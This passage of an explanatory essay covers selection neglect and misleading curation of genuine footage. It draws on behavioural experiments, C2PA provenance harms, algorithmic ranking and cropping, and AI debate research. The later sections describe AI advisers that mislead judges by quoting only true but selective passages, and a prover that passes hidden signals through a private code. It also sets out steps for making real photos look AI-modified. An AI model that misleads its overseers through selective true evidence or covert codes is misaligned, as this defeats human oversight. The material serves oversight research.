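In one of the eight tasks, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above 100" would then see the other three high numbers. She would know that the two hidden numbers were both below 100, so each was equally likely to be 50, 70 or 90 and would be 70 on average. Her best estimate was therefore:

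(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

If she forgot the hidden numbers and averaged the four on her screen, she would answer 130.

The 74 people in this version gave an average answer of 119, almost halfway between the two. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. They had the same information, but their average answer was 110, so the arithmetic was evidently not too hard for them. The first group went wrong because they had to think of the missing numbers themselves.

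Enke measures the mistake on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them. Across all eight tasks, people who saw the selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. The mistake lowered their expected earnings to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

Some participants handled the problem well and others missed it altogether, a split that the average does not show. About 60 percent of participants most often gave either the correct answer or the one that ignored the hidden numbers. Among those who followed a stable rule, 87 percent fell into one of these two groups. In three of the eight tasks, the median answer was exactly right even though the average was not.

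### From numbers to the march

Enke's model can be written as a formula for the size of the error:

error = neglect × share of items hidden × (average of the items shown − expected average of the hidden items)

In the example above, someone who ignores the hidden numbers has a neglect score of 1. Two of the six numbers are hidden, and the gap is 130 − 70 = 60, so the error is 1 × 2/6 × 60 = 20.

The formula shows roughly how the same habit could affect a viewer of the march. Suppose she sees five violent clips, knows that the curator picked them for their violence, and has good reason to expect that about 5 percent of the other 195 are violent. She should estimate that about 7 percent of all 200 clips show violence. The table gives her estimate at different levels of neglect.

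| Neglect | Her estimate of the share of violent clips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 100% |

The errors are much larger than in the experiment because the curator hid 97.5 percent of the clips, whereas the computer hid only a third of the numbers. The split between participants suggests that few viewers would answer 54 percent. An audience with an average neglect of 0.5 might consist largely of people who think the march was calm and people who think it was a riot.

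This is an extrapolation, and real viewers could do better or worse. They might remember more easily that clips are missing when almost everything is missing, or distrust an account that is obviously hostile to the marchers, whereas the computer in the experiment had no motive to suspect. But Enke's participants knew the selection rule, the number of hidden items and the range of possible values. A viewer who receives five clips from a stranger usually knows none of these, so she could be badly misled even without selection neglect.

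### Why people forget the missing items

People might know that evidence is missing but find it too hard to correct for, or they might not think of it at all. Enke ran further versions of the experiment to test which explanation was better.

In one version, the computer randomly chose four numbers to show and hid the other four. This removed the selection problem, because the hidden numbers would be 100 on average whatever the participant had guessed. If the visible numbers averaged 120, for example, the best estimate for all eight was 110. Many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see, so difficulty reasoning about selection cannot fully explain the error.

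Two other versions differed only in how awkward the numbers were. In both, a participant who had guessed "above 100" could be sure every hidden number was 70. The high numbers were all 130 in the simple version, but included 104, 114, 128 and 136 in the complex one. People neglected the hidden numbers much more in the complex version, even though those numbers were just as easy to work out and people spent longer on the task. Neglect fell when the computer drew two of these awkward numbers instead of six.

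This is probably because people busy with the visible numbers have less attention left for the hidden ones. Footage of a street fight, with shouting and a caption, is probably more absorbing than a list of numbers. If so, viewers may be most likely to forget the missing clips when the clips they see are dramatic.

Averaging the visible evidence works well when the evidence is a fair sample and the viewer knows little else about the subject. Enke cites psychological research describing people as fairly good intuitive statisticians who too readily assume that their samples are unbiased. A misleading curator benefits when viewers average what he shows them, a method that often gives them good answers elsewhere.

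### Which prompts and feedback help?

The most effective remedy in these experiments was a reminder. Enke added a note to the decision screen telling participants to remember the numbers they could not see. The note gave them no new information but reduced neglect by about half, which is further evidence that many of them had not thought of the hidden numbers.

Brenner and colleagues found something similar in legal disputes. Asking people to judge the strength of the other side's case reduced their bias towards the side they had read, but did not eliminate it. Such a prompt seems to work by making people consider specific evidence they lack. Telling people that the prison guard was unusual did not require them to do this, which may be why it helped so little.

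Practice with feedback did not help in Enke's experiment. Another 75 people first completed six similar tasks, and after each round learned the true averages and what their answers would have earned. They then did the same eight tasks as the main group and showed no sign of being less likely to neglect what they were not shown. Showing people one task at a time instead of two also made little difference to average neglect.

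Feedback may work better when someone has obviously chosen to stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory of unravelling predicts that almost all of them would disclose. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

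Senders can gain from this leniency by withholding information, just as a seller with few apples gains by saying nothing if buyers assume that his box holds more. Jin and colleagues found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and that senders who expected more leniency withheld more.

The two results on feedback don't necessarily conflict. Receivers in a disclosure game see every time a sender stays silent, so they can learn what senders usually withhold. Enke's participants learned only that their estimate had been too high or too low, and had to work out for themselves that the hidden numbers were the cause. People who watch clips online are worse off than either group, because they seldom learn what the rest of the footage showed.

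### Does a credential raise belief in the wrong thing?

A valid credential should make viewers more confident that a clip is a genuine recording. It should make them more confident in the caption only if the credential's record confirms the caption's date or place, and it should not make them more confident that the clips are typical of the event. Any experiment on credentials should test whether viewers judge these three things separately.

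Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, studied how 595 people in the United States and United Kingdom reacted to provenance information on social media posts. The information often made them trust deceptive media less, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images into one. This helps only when the deception leaves a trace in the provenance record, and five uncut clips of a march have no edit history that could warn the viewer.

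Feng and colleagues also found that participants sometimes disbelieved honest media when its provenance information was incomplete or invalid. They concluded that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the content. The same confusion could lead people to believe a misleading story more readily because its record is valid. The experiment makes this plausible, but it did not test whether credentials increase belief in a story built from selected clips.

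In its guidance on harms, C2PA advises people who view credentials that media can have valid manifests "and still be deemed to be mis or disinformation". A table of possible harms in C2PA (2024) includes "overconfidence in technical signals", which means taking the signals as proof of truth when they describe only a file's origin and editing history. The table rates this harm "High" on all five scales: severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. Only seven of the more than thirty harms are rated "High" on all five.

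These ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. According to C2PA, a task force reached them through an internal process, with advice from coalition experts and consultations by its member WITNESS, a human rights group. They are still notable because the coalition has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its own standard.

C2PA's (2024) mitigations for overconfidence mostly concern soft bindings, the approximate fingerprints that can reconnect a file with a lost manifest. For example, it recommends that a person check these matches, because software could attach the wrong record. That would prevent some false records but would do nothing about a correct record on a misleadingly chosen clip. For such clips, C2PA relies on explaining publicly that its signals do not establish truth, and on displays that help people judge for themselves.

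Another of the seven harms could make selection worse. C2PA warns that media without credentials may carry an "implied falsehood", which could discredit people who can't or don't want to use cameras that support the standard. Suppose the five violent clips come from new phones that sign their recordings, while the only clip of the police charge comes from an old phone that does not. If someone publishes the sixth clip in reply, viewers may dismiss it because it has no credential. The curator would then benefit because some witnesses could afford a new phone and others could not.

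### A true record that discredits a real photo

Young and colleagues describe an attack that makes genuine media look fake without any false statement in the record:

1. The attacker takes a real photo and opens it in an AI image editor.
2. He uses the editor's "fill" or "erase" feature to make a small change that doesn't affect the photo's meaning.
3. The editor signs the new file with an accurate record that an AI tool modified part of the picture. It also adds an invisible watermark.
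4. A website or app reads the watermark and reports only that the image is AI-generated or AI-modified.
5. Viewers cannot tell how little the AI changed, and they may reject the whole photo.

Someone who wants viewers to ignore a photo of a police officer hitting a marcher could use AI to erase a drinks can from the pavement, then circulate the edited copy. The label "AI-modified" is true of that copy, but viewers may conclude that AI added the blow. They may then disregard the original too when they judge the march. A hostile curator could use this tactic against genuine evidence that he cannot withhold because it is already public.

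A photographer who only wanted a brighter picture could also end up with the same damaging label by accident. Young and colleagues note that photo apps may apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

To address this, Young and colleagues recommend the same display they recommend for edits in general, which shows a small image of the original photo and marks the region that changed. In the example, a viewer would see that the edit affected only a patch of pavement and that the officer was already hitting the marcher in the original. They also recommend research-based display standards, because platforms currently present provenance in very different ways.

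The remedy works only if the editing software records the altered region, which the C2PA standard allows but does not require, and the platform keeps the record and lets viewers see it. The display is a sensible idea because it replaces an alarming general label with a specific fact that viewers can check. But Young and colleagues present it as a concept and leave detailed user studies to later work, so their report does not show how many people would look at the details or understand them.

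A small image of the source would do little against misleading selection. It can show what an editor changed in a photo, but not the other photos that the curator never used. The reminder in Enke's experiment suggests a different display, such as the line "5 of 200 clips from this archive". Someone would have to count the clips in the archive and publish the total, since the credentials on the five clips do not contain it.

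### A direct test with selected clips

Researchers could find out whether credentials make selection more misleading by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would need an archive of real clips from one event, in which they had already counted how many show violence. Each participant would watch five complete clips with accurate captions. The researchers would randomly vary three things:

- whether the five clips are a random sample or all violent
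- whether each clip carries a visible mark that its credential is valid
- whether the screen reminds viewers that the archive contains 195 other clips

Participants would then say how sure they are that the clips are genuine and, separately, what share of the whole archive they think shows violence. The mark ought to affect the first answer. It can also legitimately raise the second, since a viewer who had suspected that the clips were fake now has better reason to believe that at least five violent clips exist. But five clips are only 2.5 percent of the archive, so a much larger increase in her estimate would suggest that she was treating the clips' authenticity as evidence that they were typical.

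The researchers should also tell some participants exactly how they chose the clips. If the mark raises estimates only among participants who weren't told, they may be reasonably guessing that a credentialed source is also a fair one. If it raises estimates even among those who know the clips were chosen for their violence, the mark is worsening selection neglect.

The study would need about 390 people who saw the violent selection with the mark and 390 who saw it without the mark to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. Smaller studies could miss an effect of that size, and the effect would still matter if platforms showed the mark to millions of people.

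## What changes when software chooses the clips?

Software that picks, orders and crops genuine footage can mislead viewers even if its builders didn't mean it to. Its selections are harder to check than a human editor's because each viewer may get a different one, and there may be no saved copy. Experiments show that the order of genuine items can change opinions, but the effects range from very large to barely detectable. The platform that makes the selection usually also controls whether viewers can see a file's Content Credential.

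### From archive to headline in five stages

Suppose a news app makes a short item about the march from the archive of 200 clips, ten of them violent. No employee watches the footage. The software retrieves some clips, ranks them, crops them to fit a phone, cuts each one down to its highlights and writes a caption. Each of these steps can make the item misleading.

| Stage | Move that can enter | How it can happen without anyone intending it |
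|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Omission | The software searches for the word "march" and misses clips that nobody labelled |
| Ranking | Selection, reordering | People watch violent clips for longer, so the software puts those first |
| Cropping | Cropping | Flames stand out more than an empty square, so the crop centres on the burning bin |
| Highlights | Trimming | The software looks for noise and sudden movement, so it starts the clip at the punch |
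| Captioning | Recontextualisation | The software takes a date or place from a similar-looking event |

In most of these cases, the software does what its makers asked. The ranking stage can do the most damage because a slight preference among viewers can determine the whole selection. Suppose 10 of 200 clips are violent, and people tap on violent clips 6 percent of the time and on calm ones 5 percent of the time. If the software ranks clips by tap rate, all ten violent clips will come first, and a viewer who watches five clips will see only violent ones. If it instead picked clips at random in proportion to their tap rates, only about 6 percent of its picks would be violent, close to the true share of 5 percent.

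### How this differs from a human editor

An editor on deadline might choose the same five clips, but she would publish one selection for everyone, so a marcher could see it and object. Critics of the BBC's Panorama film could likewise compare a single broadcast with the original speech.

A recommendation system can give every viewer a different selection. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) studied more than 300 Americans with YouTube accounts in late 2020. According to CSMaP's *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical*, people who already doubted that the presidential election was legitimate got more recommendations for videos about election fraud. The difference was small in absolute terms; Washington Square News' *YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds* (2022) reported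 that such videos made up at most 12 of about 410 recommendations, and that some of them argued against the fraud claims. Bisbee, one of the researchers, saw the difference as evidence that the algorithm had its own influence, but not that it had radicalised anyone.

These selections are also hard to inspect afterwards. Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, point out that the sequence of videos YouTube recommends to one person disappears, even though the videos themselves stay online. As far as they know, even Google's employees can't reconstruct it. A fact-checker who hears that a feed made the march look like a riot may therefore be unable to examine that feed.

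Speed makes review harder still, because software can produce a new selection each time someone opens the app.

The software can also learn from viewers' reactions. If a viewer watches one violent clip to the end, the software may show her more and count her reactions to those as further evidence that she wants violence. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what a platform forbids, even when they say they dislike it. A system that maximises engagement could therefore come to favour the most violent clips, even if none of its rules mention violence.

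### Cropping: Twitter's photo previews

Twitter used to crop photos automatically for the previews in its feed. Its software predicted how strongly each point on a grid over the photo would attract a person's gaze, a property called *saliency*. Unless the photo was nearly symmetrical, the software chose a crop that included the highest-scoring point. It repeated this for screens of different shapes.

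In 2020, users complained that Twitter's software cropped images in favor of light-skinned faces and sometimes cropped to women's bodies instead of their heads. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who all worked for Twitter, investigated both complaints in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021).

Researchers joined photos of two celebrities side by side and recorded which photo contained the point the software scored highest, repeating this 10,000 times for each pairing of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The software favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. In the most unequal pairing they highlight, it chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5 percent of the time.

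The explanation is less clear. When the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the rest of the picture evidently affected the result. One possibility is that lighter skin contrasted more with the dark backgrounds common in these photos, but Yee and colleagues call this speculative.

There was little support for the second complaint. In a sample of 100 photos of each gender, the software cropped away from the head at most three times, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt.

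The audit also found the problem that affects ranking in the march example. Several people in a group photo may have almost equal scores, but the software always crops around the person with the highest. Everyone who posts that photo gets the same crop, and the others disappear from every preview. Yee and colleagues call this *argmax bias*, after the mathematical term for picking the highest-valued option. They suggested choosing among the high-scoring points at random or letting users decide, and recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency. In May 2021, the month the audit appeared, Twitter began to show photos of standard proportions uncropped in its phone apps.

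The audit measured whom the software kept in the frame, and it shows that an automatic crop can systematically favour some people even when its designers only wanted to show the most interesting part of a picture. It did not measure what viewers then believed. The crop affected only the preview, so a provenance record of the photo would have had no edit to list.

### Order: the same videos in a different sequence

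Epstein and Flores varied the order of videos on a simulated version of YouTube. They gave American voters who knew little about Australian politics access to the same 40 videos about the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2019 election. One group's list began with videos favouring Scott Morrison and ended with those favouring Bill Shorten. A second group's list had the reverse order, and a control group's list alternated between the two kinds.

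Participants watched for 10 to 15 minutes, so few could have got far down the list. They could choose any video, but if they did nothing, the next one on the list played automatically. In the first experiment, with 959 people, the number who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5 percent. That increase is relative to the number who preferred that candidate at the start, so in an evenly split group, support would rise from 50 percent to about 76 percent.

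A second experiment, with 491 people, disguised the bias by putting two videos for the other candidate in second and third place. The increase was 65.6 percent, and the share of people whose comments showed they had noticed bias fell from 33 to 15 percent. Apparently, including opposing videos near the top of a list can make a biased selection look fairer without making it less persuasive.

These effects are huge, but there are good reasons to doubt they would be as large elsewhere. Epstein and Flores acknowledge that their online volunteers were not representative, had no strong views about the candidates and never answered a follow-up survey. Critics had already raised similar objections to Epstein's earlier work on search results. Reason noted that it used a fake search engine and a foreign election that participants knew nothing about. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election*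 dismissed as implausible the claim that biased rankings could easily shift 20 percent of undecided voters. The Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019) reported that Google's chief executive also called Epstein's methods flawed, although the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

A larger set of experiments found much weaker effects. CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes four studies by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. About 9,000 participants watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage for an average of 23 minutes on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of the studies, participants chose freely from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly agreed with the video they had just watched. The fourth showed them a fixed sequence that became more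 extreme. The recommendations had little effect on opinions, apart from a slight move to the right among conservatives.

The two sets of results are compatible if order matters most to people who know little about a subject. Most Americans have heard arguments about gun control before, but Epstein and Flores's participants had only short biographies of the candidates to go on. Someone who wasn't at a march may be more like those participants, because she has no earlier knowledge of that day to compare with the first few clips. This is only an inference, since neither team tested footage of a news event.

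*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied the question outside the laboratory by reordering real feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to the researchers' server, where a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. This process added about three seconds when participants first opened the feed.

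After three days without changes, the experiment ran for a week. The researchers moved the hostile posts far down one group's feeds and put more of them near the top of another's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not reordered. Participants who saw less of the hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more of it felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling.

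The effects are small, and given the statistical uncertainty, each could be close to zero or roughly twice as large. Of the participants, 74 percent said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Northeastern Global News quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as saying of the reordered posts, "We didn't remove anything". That was true of the first group, yet its members saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than their control group. For most people, moving a post far enough down a feed has much the same effect as removing it.

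The researchers had no access to X's full supply of posts, so they inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds into the second group's feed rather than only reordering it. The experiment also measured feelings about a political party, not beliefs about an event. It is good evidence that an unnoticed change in a real feed can affect people, but it doesn't show how much reordered news footage would mislead them.

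The study also found that political posts got more reactions than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

### Highlights: what happened at home today

Home cameras can record dozens of events a day, and some now come with software that summarises those events. Google's *Gemini for Home* promotes a feature called Home Brief, which picks out the day's important events and describes them in words. Google tells customers on its help page, *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, "You don't need to tap every recorded event to find out what happened".

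Some omissions come from the product's rules. Google lists nine kinds of sound the software can describe, including breaking glass, screaming and gunshots. Speech is not on the list, so a calmly spoken threat at the front door would not get a sound description. Android Authority reported that Google had also stopped producing descriptions for new videos that show only unspecified motion, and had shortened the daily brief. Google said the shorter version lost no important details. Both changes make the summary easier to read but more dependent on the software recognising what matters.

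The software doesn't always recognise what a clip shows. Android Authority collected complaints from users, one of whom received a brief describing activity in a home that had been empty for 24 hours. Another said the software kept reporting cats as raccoons. These anecdotes give no error rate, and they probably reveal invented events more often than missed ones, because an owner has a reason to check the recording when the software reports a stranger in an empty house, but not when it leaves out a real one.

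To measure omissions, a tester would have to watch every recording from a set of cameras, list the events an owner would want to know about, and count how many the brief left out. Unlike the viewer of the march clips, the owner can watch all the recordings herself, but the feature is useful only if she usually doesn't.

### Who controls the credential?

Suppose the news app's software removes the first forty seconds of a video and correctly records the trim in the clip's manifest. A social media platform can still strip the manifest, keep it without displaying it, or reduce it to a label such as "captured with a camera". That label would be accurate, but the viewer wouldn't learn about the missing forty seconds.

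This can happen for ordinary technical reasons. Platforms commonly re-encode videos to save space, and the new file no longer matches the original manifest.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test in which journalists made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight major platforms using the default settings. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, in a description that users had to open. Because the clip was AI-generated, the test doesn't show directly how the platforms treat signed camera footage. But a platform that discards the whole manifest also discards any record in it that the footage was trimmed.

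A later test looked at labels instead of whether the credentials survived. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator that found large differences between platforms. For example, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, says those three did not read the field where Meta had put the information. A file can therefore contain a record that does not affect what viewers see.

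In July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership is weak evidence of how a platform treats credentials, since Google, Meta and Microsoft were already on the committee when the Post found that their platforms had removed credentials. Outside pressure may matter more. Young and colleagues report that from January 2027 California will require large platforms to keep provenance data and let users inspect it, as far as technically feasible.

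### Has any deployed system done this on purpose?

None of this evidence shows that a deployed system has deliberately selected genuine footage to deceive its user. The Twitter audit found a bias that nobody seems to have planned, and the researchers introduced the slant themselves in the ordering experiments. Epstein and Flores report finding substantial political bias on Google's search engine, YouTube and other services when they monitored the computers of 1,735 American voters in 2020. Even if they are right, the bias could come from what users click on, what other people publish, or a ranking rule with some other purpose.

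Data on what people watched can't establish deliberate deception either. As Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains, a person's viewing history combines what the platform offered with what they chose. An investigator would need the pool of available clips, the clips the user received, and evidence that the system or its operator chose them because they would create a false belief. Outsiders rarely have even the first two, but a company whose AI system selects records for the people overseeing it could at least save the full pool of records and the system's selections.

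## How well does a judge do who sees only pieces an AI picked?

People who see only genuine excerpts answer more accurately when two rival AI systems pick the excerpts than when one does. In the experiment closest to misleading curation, human judges were right 78 percent of the time with one AI adviser and 88 percent with two opposing advisers. When the single adviser misled judges, it was usually because they never saw the passages that would have proved it wrong. Researchers can measure this because they know the right answer and have all the material the AI picked from, unlike an outsider studying a news feed.

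### One sentence out of eighteen

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained programs to pick sentences from reading-comprehension exams. Each program had one answer to support, right or wrong, and could use only sentences from the passage. People then answered the question after seeing only one chosen sentence. In one set of exams, written for students of English in China, the passages had about 18 sentences and each question had four possible answers.

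People who saw no sentence chose a given wrong answer 15.8 percent of the time. One accurate sentence picked by the most effective program nearly doubled this, to 31.1 percent. The same program raised the figure for right answers from 52.5 to 74.6 percent, so the truth was still easier to support. People who picked sentences for the same purpose did about as well as the program, at 30.4 percent for wrong answers.

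In a second test, each possible answer had its own program that picked sentences from the passage to support it, and people saw all the picked sentences together. With about three sentences per passage, people reached 73.2 percent accuracy using the best programs, versus 82.3 percent with the full passage. But they reached 69.7 percent when a simple rule picked the sentences that most resembled the question, and some of the competing programs led to lower accuracy than that. In this test, competing programs didn't clearly help people more than a neutral rule did.

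### Six true pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set up a contest over images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, and the game went as follows:

1. Two players see the image. The judge does not.
2. Each player declares a digit. One is honest, and the other has to lie.
3. The players take turns to reveal one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They can't alter a pixel, and they may reveal only pixels that contain part of the pen stroke.
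4. The judge decides which of the two declared digits fits the revealed pixels better.

A liar can mislead with true pixels because digits share strokes. In an example from OpenAI, the image is a 5 and the liar has to convince the judge that it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which both digits have. The researchers trained the judge to recognise digits from randomly drawn pixels and did not retrain it on pixels that players had chosen. It therefore makes the same mistake as a viewer who takes five violent clips for a random sample.

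An honest opponent can expose the lie with a pixel that a 5 has and a 6 lacks, such as one at the right-hand end of the top bar. Irving and colleagues never let a liar play alone, so their experiment doesn't show how often she would win without an opponent. It compares the contest with random pixels:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Rival players, liar declares nothing | Rival players, liar declares a digit |
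|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures in the last column are the ones usually quoted, but they aren't directly comparable with the random-pixel results. With random pixels the judge had to choose among ten digits, whereas in the declared version it compared only two. The scoring partly made up for this by counting the liar as the winner if any of the nine false digits worked. In the undeclared version the judge again chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The gain was then 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. That is still impressive, since half of the pixels came from a player trying to mislead the judge.

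Having to declare a digit hurts the liar because she can't change her story as the honest player's pixels appear. The lies that still succeeded mostly passed other digits off as an 8 or a 9, and it was fairly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule about pen strokes, which kept the honest player from showing an empty pixel. The best proof that a 4 is not a 9 is the empty gap at the top. Someone defending the marchers could have a similar difficulty, because the best evidence might be a street where nothing happened, and people rarely film that.

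### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The pixel game gives a measured success rate but no guarantee. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for a different setup. Arthur is a program that sorts images into two classes but sees only one piece of an image at a time. Merlin picks pieces to help Arthur choose the right class, while Morgana picks pieces to make him choose the wrong one. Arthur does not know who sent the piece, and he may answer "Don't know".

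Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could score perfectly by using a private code. Suppose Arthur has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show him the sea whenever the picture has a boat and the sky whenever it has an island. Arthur would always be right, even though neither piece is evidence of a boat or an island. Morgana can exploit the code by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat, so Arthur has to stop relying on it.

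The guarantee concerns the *precision* of Merlin's pieces: if another image contains the same piece, how likely is it to belong to the same class? Let *c* be the share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's pieces, and *s* the share on which Morgana fools him, each taken from whichever class is worse. If the two classes are equally common, then on average:

precision ≥ 1 − *c* − *ks* / (1 − *c* + *ks*)

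The guarantee weakens as *k* rises. *k* is higher if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding the pieces he uses, and also if the images have a pattern that Wäldchen and colleagues call *asymmetric feature correlation*. If *c* and *s* are both 5 percent, the guaranteed precision is 90 percent when *k* is 1 and 71 percent when *k* is 6. When *k* is 20, it is 44 percent, which is useless because a coin toss would do better.

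Their example of the awkward pattern uses fish and fruit. In class A, six pictures each show one fish, and a seventh shows six pieces of fruit. In class B, six pictures each show one of those pieces of fruit, and a seventh shows all six fish. Every fish and every piece of fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence of either class. But if Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, Arthur is right about 12 of the 14 pictures even though what he sees is worthless as evidence, and Morgana can fool him only on the two crowded pictures.

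Nobody can yet confirm that a real collection of images is free of this pattern. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit the pattern even where it exists. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their method, describes the same weakness. The proof also assumes that there are only two classes and that every image clearly belongs to one of them.

The formula was tested on pairs of handwritten digits, where it was possible to count how many other images contained the same piece. The measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum. The two values were close when Merlin could show larger pieces, but far apart when the pieces were very small.

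A test on census records more closely resembles curation by someone with something to hide. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show him one field from each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the field "sex". When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women. Both fields were genuine and looked harmless, but Arthur could tell the person's sex from which one Merlin showed.

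When they then required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 percent of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped that, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45 percent, close to chance. The penalty worked only because the researchers had first removed two fields, marital status and relationship, that largely reveal a person's sex.

Five violent clips of the march would fail the same test, because a hostile curator could find such clips even if the march had been peaceful. If a viewer doesn't know who chose the clips, her safest answer is "Don't know".

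The guarantee does not extend to debates like the pixel game. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample in which Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's pieces together and is always right, even though no piece is informative by itself. A judge's correct verdicts in such a debate therefore don't show that the individual pieces are good evidence.

### Quotations that pass a check

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested people and language models as judges. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. AI advisers could read the whole story, argue in their own words and quote from it. Software marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched the story's text.

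This check authenticates each quotation separately, so it proves that the words are in the story but doesn't show what the adviser left out.

A lone adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge didn't know which. When there were two advisers, one defended the right answer and the other defended the wrong one.

| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
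|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed advisers | 88% | 76% |

The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. For each argument, the researchers generated 16 versions and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The human results for one and two advisers come from 953 judgments by 21 people, and the advantage of two advisers was statistically significant.

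The 78 percent averages over advisers defending the right answer and advisers defending the wrong one, and the second case matters most here. Even if judges were never wrong when the adviser was right, they were wrong at most 44 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong. Judges with no help were wrong 40 percent of the time, though on a different batch of questions. So dishonest advisers probably did not make human judges much less accurate than judges with no help. The effect is milder than the one Perez and colleagues found, perhaps because Khan and colleagues' judges knew that the adviser might be wrong and because the adviser had to answer questions.

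Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74 percent of the errors with one adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when they got none, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed. A viewer who asks a curator for calmer clips has the same difficulty.

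With two advisers, the most common problem was that the honest one chose poor quotes, which contributed to 67 percent of the errors. The story often contained a decisive passage that the honest adviser didn't quote.

When Khan and colleagues made a lone adviser more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate. Making both debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, because the extra skill helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than the other.

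They also tested how much the quotation check helps. AI judges did worst when advisers could only argue, better when advisers could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. Authenticating each item therefore helps a lot, even when advisers choose what to quote. It stops them from inventing an entirely different story, but they can still leave out parts of the real one.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

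Hearing from two advisers instead of one has again helped human judges, but it has not reliably helped AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study included 507 human judgments, in which people chose between two statements, read the arguments, and chose again. Those who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct. Those who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

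The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below 50 percent. Tossing a coin the second time would have raised the group's score by almost nine points. The experiment also had no hidden text and no check on quotations, so it supports the general ranking but doesn't repeat the test of selective quotation.

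AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest AI judges did better when two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when the advisers debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

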